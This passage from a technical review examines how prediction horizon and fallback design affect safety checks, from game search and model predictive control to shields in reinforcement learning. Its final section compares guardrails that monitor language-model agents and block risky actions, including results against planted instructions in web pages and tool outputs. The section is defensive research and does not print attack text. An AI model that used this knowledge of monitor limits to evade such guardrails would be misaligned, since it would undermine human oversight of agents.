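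This happens even in a simple game where every position offers two moves and a player wins by moving to a position that is lost for the opponent. Suppose the program's evaluation misjudges 10% of won positions and 10% of lost ones. In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. If the program looks one move further and evaluates those two positions instead, it gets the wrong answer when either evaluation is wrong, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. In a won position the error rate falls, but only to about 7%, so the average error rate rises.

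Now let the program choose between a winning move and a losing one, tossing a coin if they look equal. Assume that the outcomes at the end of the game are independent and that 62% of positions at every level are wins for the player to move. The calculation then gives:

| Extra moves of lookahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the winning move | 90% | 87% | 86% | 82% | 81% |

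The evaluation is equally accurate at every depth, so the decline comes entirely from how the search combines the evaluation's errors. A search that reached the end of the game would make no mistakes, because it would use the actual results.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, studied which properties of a game cause the effect. According to the summary in Nguyen and Ramanujan's *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), they found it strongest when each position offers many moves, nearby positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation can take only a few different values. More moves mean more chances for one wrong evaluation to decide the result. If nearby positions have similar values, a good position usually leads to several other good ones, so one misjudgement matters less. A finely graded evaluation also weakens the effect,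 because a slightly wrong score does not necessarily turn a win into a loss.

Chess mostly avoids lookahead pathology because its positions usually resemble those a move away. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) calls this dependence between positions the most common explanation for why real games avoid the problem, and adds that a realistic model of the evaluation's errors might be enough to make it disappear. Deeper search was a key reason for the success of the chess computer Deep Blue. But Nau and colleagues found some situations with the pathology in all the games they tested: two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which one player slides numbered tiles into order.

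The 8-puzzle is closer to a safety check because it has no opponent. According to *Thinking Too Much*, which studies route finding, lookahead pathology is a practical problem in searches without an opponent, but mainly a theoretical one in two-player games. The earlier studies it describes differ on the remedy. Luštrek found that, on small artificial search trees, evaluations prevent the pathology if they never overestimate the remaining distance and are consistent from one position to the next. Sadikov and Bratko found that pessimistic evaluations, which overestimate the distance, prevent it in the 8-puzzle. A designer therefore can't assume that biasing a check's evaluation towards caution will make deeper search reliable.

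Physical systems probably have some of chess's protection, since braking slightly harder or softer usually leads to similar futures, but they have less of it when objects make contact. A check that labels each predicted state only "safe" or "unsafe" also uses the coarsest possible evaluation.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Many newer programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through the Go program AlphaGo. In its most widely used version, UCT, the program repeatedly walks down the tree of moves, favoring those with good average results or few visits. At the end of each walk, it evaluates one new position and adds the result to the averages along the path. A constant, c, sets how strongly the program favors rarely visited moves.

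Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT on artificial games whose difficulty depends on a number they call the critical rate. In every position that a player can win, one move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability equal to the critical rate. Every move therefore keeps the win at a rate of 0, and only one does at a rate of 1.

For a critical rate of 1, they proved that a search of n positions shows lookahead pathology if

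$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{n^3}{2\log n}},$$

even if every evaluation is correct. With such a large c, the program spreads its visits evenly over the tree. The good move and the bad move then lead to increasingly similar mixtures of won and lost positions. With two moves per position, the difference between their shares of wins halves at each level, so averaging over deeper positions hides which move is better. The averaging causes the failure here, as the evaluations contain no errors to amplify.

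For n = 1,000, the formula requires c to be about 8,500, but in the experiments the problem often appeared at much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting and varied the search from 10 to 100,000 iterations. At a critical rate of 1, longer searches led to worse decisions for every exploration constant, number of moves and evaluation method they tried. At a rate of 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves and even exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. UCT showed few signs of it in Pearl's original games, which had to be small enough to fit in memory.

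They also used a strong engine to estimate critical rates in chess. About 40–50% of the sampled positions had a rate above 0.9, so chess contains regions that resemble the difficult artificial games. This doesn't show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess, and they left real applications to future work. They advise plotting decision quality against the amount of search before relying on the program, which would suit a safety check equally well.

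### Unstable control with an exact model

Receding-horizon control can fail at a longer horizon even if the model and the search are both exact. A controller is stable if it brings the system to its target and keeps it there. Suppose an input of size u raises a system's output by u two steps later, lowers it by 2u three steps later, and then has no further effect. The target output is 0, and at each step the controller minimises the sum of the squared outputs over the next N steps, plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared inputs.

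Suppose the last input was 1. With N = 1, no new input can change the next output, so the optimal input is 0 and the system soon settles at its target. With N = 2, the controller predicts that the old input will lower the output by 2, and counteracts this with a new input of 2/1.1 = 1.82. That input will lower the output by 3.64 one step later, which is beyond the horizon. At the next step, the controller counteracts this drop with an even larger input, and so on.

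| Horizon N | Each new input, as a multiple of the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | stable |
| 2 | 1.82 | unstable |
| 3 | 1.37 | unstable |
| 4 | 0.84 | stable |
| 5 | 0.59 | stable |

The two-step horizon includes the benefit of each input but ends before its harmful effects appear. Replanning makes this worse because the controller repeats the mistake at every step. A real motor or valve has a maximum output, which would stop the inputs from growing but could leave the system swinging back and forth across a constraint.

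In *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*, Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023) warn that a longer horizon can make a controller unstable, even though an infinite horizon would make it stable under standard conditions. They note that a finite horizon can destabilise even simple systems that are stable without control, such as water tanks.

*Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* (2021) reports such a case with four connected tanks, whose water levels have the same kind of hidden instability as the example above. With the original cost function, a controller that planned 14 steps (42 seconds) ahead could not hold the levels at their targets.

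The same paper reports a simulation of a chain of masses, springs and dampers with N = 5. At first, one version of the controller was almost indistinguishable from the optimal one. Small oscillations then grew until the control input was switching between its two limits. The controller would have appeared to work in a short test, so tests that compare horizons need to run long enough for slow oscillations to develop.

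A long enough horizon can also avoid the problem. Primbs and Nevistić (1993), in *Constrained Finite Receding Horizon Linear Quadratic Control*, showed for linear systems that such a horizon keeps the optimization problem feasible and the controller stable without any condition on where the plan ends. Engineers can calculate this horizon in advance. Köhler and colleagues also restate a standard theorem for controllers with a suitable terminal set and terminal cost (an estimate of the cost after the horizon). Under the theorem's assumptions, the controller is stable from every state for which a plan exists, whatever the horizon length N.

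For the four tanks, adding a terminal cost and a cost for deviations in the whole state gave a provably stable controller at a horizon of N = 10. This shorter horizon worked because inputs that caused harm later no longer lowered the total cost.

These results concern controllers that minimise a running cost. A predictive safety filter minimises only the change to the proposed action, so the results don't apply to it directly. They matter when a check ranks its backup plans by cost, or when the fallback is itself a receding-horizon controller.

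### When the solver has to stop early

The examples so far allow the solver to finish. Liao-McPherson, Skibik and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Closed-Loop Stability for Linear Model Predictive Control*, studied controllers that run a fixed number of solver iterations at each time step and start from the previous, unfinished solution. The speed of a basic gradient solver depends on the problem's condition number κ, which measures how much more sharply the cost curves in some directions than in others. Each iteration multiplies the remaining error by at most

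$$\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}.$$

Ten iterations are guaranteed to remove at least 87% of the error when κ = 10, but only 2% when κ = 1,000. A longer horizon adds inputs to the plan and raises κ, so ten iterations can leave the solver much further from the best plan.

A longer horizon also weakens the guarantee on how well the controller tolerates an unfinished plan. This effect levels off for stable systems but keeps growing for unstable ones. Liao-McPherson and colleagues calculated both effects for a pendulum balanced on a cart, with an exact model and a limit on the motor's force. As the horizon N increased, their stability guarantee eventually failed. The guarantee is conservative, so its failure doesn't prove that the pendulum would fall, but the number of iterations needed in simulation followed the same trends.

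Shortening the horizon can therefore restore stability, which Liao-McPherson and colleagues call "somewhat counterintuitive". It also shrinks the set of starting states from which the controller succeeds. A strongly leaning pendulum may need more steps of limited force to recover than a short plan contains. For a safety check, a shorter horizon would improve control near the middle of the safe region but make emergencies near its edge harder to handle. More iterations or a better-scaled problem can improve stability without shrinking the set of workable starting states, if there is time for them.

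Some checks calculate a probability of safety instead of solving for a plan, and the computation they need can grow even faster as the horizon lengthens. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) used a check called a shield, which calculates how likely each action is to be safe using logical rules and noisy sensor readings. They tested several horizons in a game based on Pacman, where an agent collects stars and avoids moving ghosts. Before training, a program compiles the rules into a circuit, which the shield then evaluates for the current readings.

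| Horizon | Sensors | Circuit size | Time per evaluation | Violations during training (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 steps | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 steps | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not reported |

The number of sensors grows slowly, but the circuit has to cover combinations of ghost positions and moves, and Yang and colleagues describe its growth as exponential. Over the three horizons they could compare, looking further ahead made the agent safer and raised its return. With a four-step horizon, one evaluation for each of the 600,000 training steps would take 190 days. Computing time therefore limited the useful horizon well before there was any sign that looking further ahead did harm.

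Sampling methods can limit computing time by trying a fixed number of plans, but each plan becomes less likely to be safe as N grows. Suppose half of the possible actions at each step are safe, whatever came before. A random 10-step plan is then safe about once in 1,000 attempts, and 512 random plans include a safe one 39% of the time. At 20 steps, that chance falls to 0.05%, so the check would block a harmless action almost every time, even with an exact model. Practical samplers do better because they concentrate on the best plans from earlier rounds, but lengthening the horizon without adding samples, as in HaM-World's tests, still makes a safe plan harder to find.

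### Safe planning at 10, 20 and 30 steps

Younger's study compared search methods at different horizons and measured both return and safety violations. A simulated robot had to drive to a series of goals without entering marked hazards. Each episode ended at the first violation or after 1,000 steps. The planner used a world model learned entirely from recorded data. At every step, the planner looked for a high-return sequence of N actions that the model predicted would keep the robot at a distance from all hazards, then executed the first action and replanned.

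Two of the methods, MPPI and CEM, draw many random action sequences, concentrate on the best ones and repeat for six rounds. Younger's own method, successive convexification, improves a single plan. It replaces the model with a linear approximation around that plan, solves the simpler problem and repeats up to 40 times. The method searches only near its starting point, so its main version starts from a plan found by a small MPPI search with 512 sequences per round.

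The search's starting point had a large effect. In the main comparison at N = 10, the version with a sampled start violated a constraint in 21% of episodes. Starting from the planner's previous plan, with the same models and safety constraint, raised this to 58%, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The tests at longer horizons used 30 episodes per setting on the easier of two tasks. Younger reports that every planner became safer as the horizon grew. To compare the methods fairly, Younger also gave MPPI and CEM enough sequences to use about as much time as the new method: 65,536 per round at N = 10, 95,040 at N = 20 and 120,000 at N = 30. The returns at the two longer horizons were:

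| Planner | N = 20 | N = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Successive convexification with sampled start | 2.34 | 2.26 |
| MPPI, 512 sequences | 2.07 | 1.59 |
| CEM, 512 sequences | 2.58 | 1.22 |
| MPPI, equal time | 1.69 | 1.13 |
| CEM, equal time | 1.41 | 1.28 |

With 512 sequences, both samplers had lower returns at 30 steps than at 20, while the new method's return hardly changed. The new method's advantage over these samplers was statistically significant only against CEM at 30 steps. Its advantage in return over the equal-time samplers was significant at both horizons.

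The evidence that the new method is safer is much weaker. At N = 10 it had significantly fewer violations than equal-time MPPI, by 16.7 percentage points, but its 10-point advantage over CEM was not significant. At N = 20 it had one violation fewer than each equal-time sampler in 30 episodes, and at N = 30 it had one more. Even the advantage over MPPI at N = 10 did not appear across all six models that Younger trained for that horizon, where the new method and the equal-time samplers had almost the same violation rate.

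At 30 steps, CEM barely improved with more than 200 times as many sequences and MPPI did worse, so a shortage of samples doesn't seem to explain the samplers' lower returns. With only 30 episodes per setting, though, the effect of the extra sequences could be due to chance. The new method also had trouble with longer plans. It converged on 53% of steps at N = 20 and 32% at N = 30, and its planning time rose from under a second at N = 10 to between 2 and 4 seconds.

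A more basic problem with the comparison across horizons is that Younger trained a separate world model for each N, on sequences of N + 1 steps, and only one per horizon. The longer-horizon models may have been better at predicting hazards, or worse at predicting return, so the study doesn't show that raising N with a fixed model would make this robot safer.

Younger's data also allow a rough test of whether a larger search finds more plans that are safe only in the model. Some violations occurred even though the model had judged every preceding plan safe. Over 720 episodes at N = 10, the number of these violations rose from 5 to 7 for MPPI and from 6 to 13 for CEM when the planner searched 128 times as many sequences. Both increases point in that direction, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

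Most violations instead happened because the planner found only plans that the model predicted to be unsafe. It had no fallback, so it carried out the first action of the best plan it had found. For each planner, between 93% and 98% of violations came within N steps of such a plan.

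## What happens when no plan passes the check

A safety check, unlike Younger's planner, needs a fallback for when it finds no acceptable plan. It can reuse the last plan that passed, relax the constraints and steer back, switch to a fixed emergency manoeuvre, or allow the least risky actions available. Each fallback relies on different assumptions, which matter more when the fallback is used often.

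### Reusing the last plan that passed

SafeMPC, the method that Koller and colleagues tested on a pendulum, always stores the latest plan that passed. Such a plan is a list of N control rules, $\pi^0,\pi^1,\dots,\pi^{N-1}$, that brings the system into the terminal safe set. SafeMPC applies $\pi^0$, measures the new state and looks for a new plan. If it finds none, it moves the old plan forward by one step and adds the terminal set's known controller, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$, at the end:

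$$(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^{N-1},\pi_{\text{safe}}).$$

SafeMPC repeats this until it finds a new plan or the known controller takes over. The initial stored plan is $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ repeated N times, so the system has to start inside the set.

A check has recursive feasibility if a valid plan at one step guarantees a valid plan at the next. With an exact model, the shifted plan is valid at the next step because its first N−1 actions met the constraints one step earlier, and the known controller adds a final action that keeps the system in the terminal safe set.

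With an inexact model, the system doesn't arrive exactly where the plan predicted, so the remaining actions lead to slightly different states. A state that was i+1 steps ahead is now i steps ahead, so it needs only the smaller margin for step i. The shifted plan still passes if the margin shrinks by at least as much as one step of model error has moved the state.

The argument fails if the model error is larger than the designer assumed. For example, the lean of the balancing machine from the section on uncertainty grows by 20% per step and must stay below 1, and each correction is at most 0.3. An ideal check that assumes pushes of at most 0.1 accepts any lean up to 1. If the real pushes can reach 0.15, the machine is safe only up to a lean of 0.75, because beyond that the growth and repeated pushes together can outweigh the strongest correction.

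Suppose the machine starts at 0.9 and every push is 0.15. Even with full correction at each step, the lean goes to 0.93, then 0.966, then 1.009. The check finds a valid plan at 0.93 and 0.966, and first fails to find one at 1.009, when the machine has already broken the limit. The stored plan can't be trusted either, because it relies on the same wrong bound.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's guarantee for their predictive safety filter also requires the model error to be small enough for the chosen margin. They suggest finding the limit by lowering the permitted error until every simulated run stays within the tightened constraints. If the simulations leave out conditions that occur in use, this limit may be too high.

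An old plan can also become unsafe when the surroundings change. Suppose a car's last valid plan was to change lanes and stop, and another car has since moved into that lane. The other car may be why the check now finds no plan, yet the fallback steers towards it. SafeMPC's control rules correct differences between the system's real and predicted state, but they don't react to a new obstacle. Longer plans leave more time for such changes. With half-second steps, the last action of a 20-step plan begins 9.5 seconds after the check found the plan.

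### Relaxing the constraints

An unexpected disturbance can push a system into a state from which the filter finds no plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor errors in the design assumptions can cause this, and that the filter then fails to provide a safe input when the system needs one most.

A common remedy is to let each predicted state violate its constraint by some amount, called slack. An optimiser first finds the smallest total slack that any plan needs. The filter then picks the plan within this total whose first input is closest to the proposed one. This problem always has a solution, but the solution may not lead back to safety. Suppose the best plan breaks a speed limit by 0.3 m/s five steps ahead. One step later, the shifted plan breaks it by the same amount four steps ahead. The total slack is unchanged, so nothing forces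 the violation to shrink.

Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this by making the constraints stricter further into the plan. If the speed limit falls by 0.02 m/s with each predicted step, a violation of 0.40 m/s five steps away shrinks to 0.38 m/s when it is four steps away, so moving the plan forward reduces the slack. For the last predicted state, they use a control barrier function, which here measures the state's distance from the terminal safe set. Some available input can always reduce this distance. They prove that the system returns towards the states that need no slack if the slack at the last state counts heavily enough in the total.

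The proof covers only a limited region around those states and assumes that the model is accurate during the recovery. If the pushes on the balancing machine stop when its lean is 1.009, full correction brings it back to 0.91. From a lean of 1.5 or more, the machine falls even with full correction and no further pushes, although the relaxed problem still has a solution.

Relaxing constraints also makes sense only when the system can undo the violation. For example, a motor that briefly exceeds its temperature limit can cool down, but a car can't undo a collision.

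### Switching to a fixed backup policy

Model predictive shielding relies on a single emergency manoeuvre, the backup policy, which the designer prepares in advance, rather than searching for a plan. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), the check predicts where the learned policy's next action would lead and simulates the backup policy from there for N steps. If the simulation reaches a set of states in which the backup policy stays safe forever, the system executes the learned action. Otherwise it executes the backup policy, which the check at the previous step has already shown to be safe.

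The check tests only one manoeuvre, so a fatal action can look safe only if the model is wrong about that manoeuvre, whereas in a search through many plans, an error about any one of them can be enough. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) allows for random disturbances by tightening the constraints along the backup path.

The guarantee depends on the backup policy and the set of states where that policy stays safe, and the 2019 method takes both as given. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) does too, even though it learns the system's dynamics. Its safety proof doesn't depend on the learned policy, so the learner can change freely.

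A fixed manoeuvre can also cause many false alarms. The check rejects an action if the backup policy could not take over afterwards, even if the system would be safe without the backup. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulated robot in a narrow hallway. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passes through at twice the robot's top speed, and the only refuge on the way to the goal is a pocket in the side wall. With model predictive shielding, the robot retreats to the pocket whenever the obstacle approaches and never reaches the goal.

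Another method, gatekeeper, solves the problem by looking further ahead. It checks whether the robot could follow its own policy for longer before switching to the backup policy. If any switching time up to 10 seconds works, it accepts the action. The robot waits in the pocket while the obstacle passes, then leaves and reaches the goal. In a second simulation, a car drives along a clear motorway lane, with a lane change as its backup manoeuvre. Kim and colleagues averaged each result over five trials.

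| | Own policy in control, hallway | Own policy in control, motorway | Computing time, hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 67.5% | 1.3 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | 100% | 10.9 ms |

A longer horizon made fallback less frequent here. Kim and colleagues prove that, when gatekeeper runs a new check, it accepts every action that model predictive shielding accepts. Testing the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time in the hallway to 1.3 ms. But gatekeeper tests up to 100 switching times there and needs only one to pass, so there are again many chances for a model error to let a fatal action through. If the only valid switch is several seconds away, the robot has no proven escape until then, and an obstacle that speeds up before that point could leave it with no safe option.

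*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) improves how the system recovers when its check rejects an action. A planner looks five steps ahead for the sequence of actions with the best predicted return, considering only sequences in which the backup policy could take over at every step. If it finds none, the system uses the fixed backup policy.

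On eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, this reduced the average number of rejected actions per episode from 90 to 21, according to the paper's results table. (The text gives 124.1 and 24.7, but the table fits the 76% reduction that Banerjee and colleagues report elsewhere.) With the fixed backup policy, rejections often increased during training. The learner headed more directly for its goal and met an obstacle, and the backup policy pushed it back, so it never learned a way around.

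Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the return lost during recovery shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead, if the model is exact and the search has unlimited time. In practice, planning one step ahead did not work, and computation grew roughly exponentially with the number of steps. Planning five steps ahead took about 0.4 s each time in unoptimised code, which is longer than the 0.25 s the braking car from the first section had to spare.

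Many backup policies stop the system, which is not safe everywhere. In Kim and colleagues' hallway, the obstacle would hit a robot that stopped outside the pocket.

A fallback can also cause harm after the system has stopped. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the person about 6 metres. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but the software had not recognised that someone was under the car. The dragging resulted from the fallback's wrong assumptions and was unrelated to a long prediction horizon.

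### How the horizon affects the use of fallback

With a longer horizon, an ideal stop-required check needs its fallback in fewer states. An ideal collision-only check needs it in more states, but all of them are real emergencies.

In a real check, margins that grow with each step can reverse the benefit. For their 2018 pendulum, Wabersich and Zeilinger reduced each limit at step i by the fraction

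$$0.02\times\frac{1-0.99^{\,i/2}}{1-0.99^{\,1/2}}.$$

At the paper's horizon of 20 steps, the check reduces the angle allowed by the terminal safe set by 38%, so a plan has to end within 18.6 degrees of hanging straight down instead of 30. At 58 steps the reduction exceeds 100%, and a filter with the same settings would find no plan from any state, even with the pendulum hanging still.

A search that misses long plans has the same effect. In either case, the check triggers the fallback in situations that are not dangerous, and the system's safety then depends on whether the stored plan is still valid or the backup policy suits the situation.

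### Allowing the least risky actions

Some systems can't eliminate the risk of a violation, so their shields limit it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield that normally allows an action if the system can then complete the next N steps with at least a 95% chance of avoiding a violation. If no action meets this standard, the shield allows every action whose probability of safety is within 1 percentage point of the best available.

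A longer horizon can trigger this fallback because risk adds up over the steps. Suppose that even the safest behaviour carries a 0.1% risk of a violation at each step. The total risk stays below 5% for horizons up to 51 steps. From 52 steps on, no action meets the normal standard, so the shield is always in fallback.

The fallback can make the shield more permissive when the safest action is riskier. If the safest action has a 4.9% risk, the normal rule allows only actions with a risk of up to 5%. If it has a 5.1% risk, the fallback allows risks of up to 6.1%.

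Brorholt and colleagues' shield knows which transitions between states are possible but has to learn their probabilities from the agent's experience. It keeps a range of plausible values for each probability and assumes the worst case within it. The researchers updated the shield every 1,000 episodes and tested horizons from 6 to 200 steps in five simulated environments:

- **Aircraft:** the agent's plane has to keep its vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
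- **Antlion:** an ant walks around a predator to reach a goal and is more likely to slip towards the predator when it is close.
- **Sinkholes:** the agent chooses between several goals and has to avoid holes.
- **Crossroads:** the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, and follows it for 100 steps.
- **Gravity:** the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, which can pull it in.

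The table gives the reward that the final policy earned and the probability that an episode was unsafe, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Horizon N | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.5 / 8.2% | 6.4 / 3.1% | 48.5 / 3.3% | 9.6 / 40.1% | 24.6 / 47.1% |
| 12 | 14.8 / 8.2% | 5.9 / 3.8% | 54.8 / 3.4% | 9.6 / 40.1% | 23.2 / 33.3% |
| 25 | 14.9 / 8.3% | 5.7 / 4.2% | 56.3 / 3.7% | 9.6 / 40.1% | 22.2 / 21.5% |
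| 50 | 14.9 / 8.3% | 4.7 / 4.9% | 57.1 / 3.4% | 9.6 / 40.1% | 19.4 / 13.2% |
| 75 | 14.9 / 8.3% | 4.4 / 4.4% | 56.4 / 3.7% | 9.6 / 40.1% | 13.6 / 6.9% |
| 100 | 14.9 / 8.3% | 5.3 / 4.4% | 57.1 / 3.7% | 5.1 / 0.0% | 8.3 / 4.0% |
| 125 | 14.9 / 8.3% | 5.4 / 4.0% | 57.1 / 3.7% | 5.1 / 0.0% | 5.2 / 2.7% |
| 150 | 14.9 / 8.3% | 5.1 / 3.6% | 57.1 / 3.9% | 5.1 / 0.0% | 3.8 / 2.5% |
| 175 | 14.9 / 8.3% | 5.4 / 3.6% | 57.2 / 3.7% | 5.1 / 0.0% | 2.9 / 2.0% |
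| 200 | 14.9 / 8.3% | 5.3 / 3.1% | 57.2 / 3.6% | 5.1 / 0.0% | 1.2 / 1.5% |

At the crossroads, a longer horizon didn't affect safety until it was long enough to reveal the danger. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With horizons of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road. Most of the danger is probably near the far end of the risky road. If it were spread evenly, the total risk would exceed the shield's 5% limit within 11 steps, and even the 12-step shield would have blocked that road.

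In the gravity environment, safety improved with every increase in the horizon, but the reward almost disappeared. Much of that loss seems to come from the shield's pessimism about probabilities it has not learned well. With a horizon of 100 steps, the learned shield earned a reward of 8.3 with 4.0% of episodes unsafe, while a shield that used the true probabilities earned 19.9 with 4.5% unsafe.

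The antlion results are harder to explain. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 3.1% at 6 steps to 4.9% at 50, then fell back to 3.1% at 200. The fairly smooth rise and fall looks more like a real effect than chance, but the table doesn't show how much the results varied between repetitions. The looser limit used in fallback could be part of the cause.

Brorholt and colleagues discuss the horizon only briefly. They explain that aircraft episodes end after 20 steps, which makes longer horizons redundant, and they point out the pattern in the gravity and crossroads environments. They don't discuss antlion or sinkholes. They report how often the shield used its fallback under different ways of learning the probabilities, but not at different horizons, so we can't tell from their results whether a longer horizon led to more fallback, or whether fallback made any policy less safe.

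The least-risky rule picks the action with the lowest worst-case risk, which can simply be the one whose risk the shield has estimated most precisely. According to the reported fallback rates, the pessimistic shield was mostly in fallback before its first update, since every action seemed unsafe. In most environments the normal rule soon took over, but in the aircraft environment the shield continued to rely mainly on its fallback. The agent had found an imperfect route early and used it often, so the shield's risk estimates for that route were precise, while its estimates for unexplored routes remained very uncertain. The shield then kept the agent on the familiar route even though a safer one might have existed.

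### Counting corrections further ahead

Looking further ahead can also make a filter's corrections gentler. An ordinary predictive safety filter minimises only its correction to the present action, so it may let the system come very close to a limit and then correct it sharply. The controller then steers the system back toward the limit, the filter corrects it again, and the system starts to oscillate, which engineers call chattering.

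*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) changed the filter to minimise a weighted sum of its next M corrections. The filter predicts what the controller will propose by simulating the controller on the model. The researchers tried M = 2, 5 and 10, and kept the constraint horizon N at 20 steps in simulation and 10 steps on a real drone.

In a simulation of a cart carrying a pole, the new filter cut the median largest correction by up to 52%. Solving the problem took about 7% longer with M = 2, 22% longer with M = 5 and 60% longer with M = 10. The researchers then flew a small drone five times with each setting, using a controller that would have broken the position and speed limits without the filter.

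| Corrections counted, M | Average largest correction | Steps with a correction, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 m | 76 |
| 2 | 0.45 m | 81 |
| 5 | 0.42 m | 175 |
| 10 | 0.30 m | 194 |

With M = 10, the filter intervened earlier and more than twice as often, but more gently. The drone's oscillation near the limit shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm.

Gentler corrections may also help preserve recursive feasibility. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set their error bound at the largest one-step error they saw in flights made to measure the drone's behaviour. They warn that chattering can cause rapid input changes that such flights don't cover. The real error may then exceed the bound, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

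M affects only which valid plan the filter chooses, so it doesn't change which states have a valid plan. The extra interventions therefore don't come from using a fallback more often, unless the longer solving time makes the filter miss its deadline.

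## Risk prediction for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools, clicking and typing commands, so a lookahead safety check has to predict consequences that no equation of motion describes. Suppose an agent setting up a Python project changes the computer's system-wide Python version. The project now runs, but programs that relied on the old version stop working, and fixing them may require reinstalling the operating system. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a case like this in *SafePred* and argue that a guardrail that judged only the immediate effect would probably allow the change.

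### From proposed action to verdict

SafePred is a guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. The agent first proposes an action. A second language model, the world model, then receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety rules. It predicts how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether the action is irreversible.

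The same model then lists the rules that these consequences would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is no higher than a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and a suggestion, revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a set number of attempts.

The predictive safety filter from the first section allows an action because it has found a backup plan, whereas SafePred allows one because its world model predicts no violation. SafePred's evidence is weaker because the forecast may miss a danger. A forecast of several steps also has to include the agent's later choices, which the filter never needs to predict. SafePred's fallback is to request another proposal, while the fallbacks in the previous section were mostly plans or manoeuvres that could keep the system safe.

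### How far ahead four guardrails look

SafePred predicts only the next screen in detail. It forecasts the longer run in a short verbal judgement that has no fixed number of steps. Chen and colleagues chose not to simulate several screens in a row because they consider such simulations unreliable when pages change or an attacker can plant instructions at any point.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that looks about two actions ahead. It runs on a server that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. When the agent calls a tool, a trained language model predicts the resulting state and labels it safe, critical or unsafe. In an unsafe state, harm has already occurred or every available action leads to it, much like the irrecoverable states of Thomas and colleagues. A critical state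 is still safe, but at least one action there could cause serious harm.

SafeMCP blocks a call that would lead to an unsafe state. Otherwise it lets the call run and removes dangerous tools from the list the agent sees next. For example, an agent with administrator access might lose the tool that switches off the firewall but keep the one that configures a single port. The agent can then continue its task without a refusal.

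*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network instead of written forecasts. A language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, and the network predicts the compressed state that would follow the proposed action. From this one predicted state, it estimates the risk that the action itself is hazardous and the risk that the trajectory is heading towards a hazard.

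The training target for the second risk is 1 at the step just before the first hazardous action, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at all earlier steps. These three steps are the time window of a failure label, not the horizon N.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sets no limit on the horizon. Its language model, VANGUARD, learns to read the trajectory so far, predict a summary of the rest and judge safety from both. During training, a summary earned reward for resembling the real continuation and for leading to the right verdict. When the reward depended only on resemblance, the summaries were less useful for judging safety, and attacks on the finished system succeeded about twice as often.

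### The case for foresight

All four groups report large gains in safety, mostly with little loss of useful work. The table gives one result for each guardrail. The tests and scoring rules differ, so these results can't be used to rank the guardrails.

| Guardrail and test | Safe without it | Safe with it | Useful work without it | Useful work with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred, web pages with planted instructions | 54.8% | 97.6% | 63.1% | 97.6% |
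| SafeMCP, GPT-4o with simulated tools and unclear requests | 42% | 99% | 25% | 22% |
| DreamGuard, 100 security cases | 18.8% | 72.9% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| VANGUARD, tools that return planted instructions | 83.4% | 94.6% | 68.0% | 68.0% |

Xiong and colleagues provide the best evidence that foresight itself helps. Averaged over three benchmarks, attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time against the full system and 12.3% when VANGUARD had to judge without first writing a summary of the predicted future. With a summary of the true future, the rate was 5.2%, so VANGUARD's own forecasts provided about 70% of the benefit of perfect ones. A version trained without forecasting did worse still, at 14.9%, so the gain isn't only an effect of removing an input that VANGUARD had learned to rely on.

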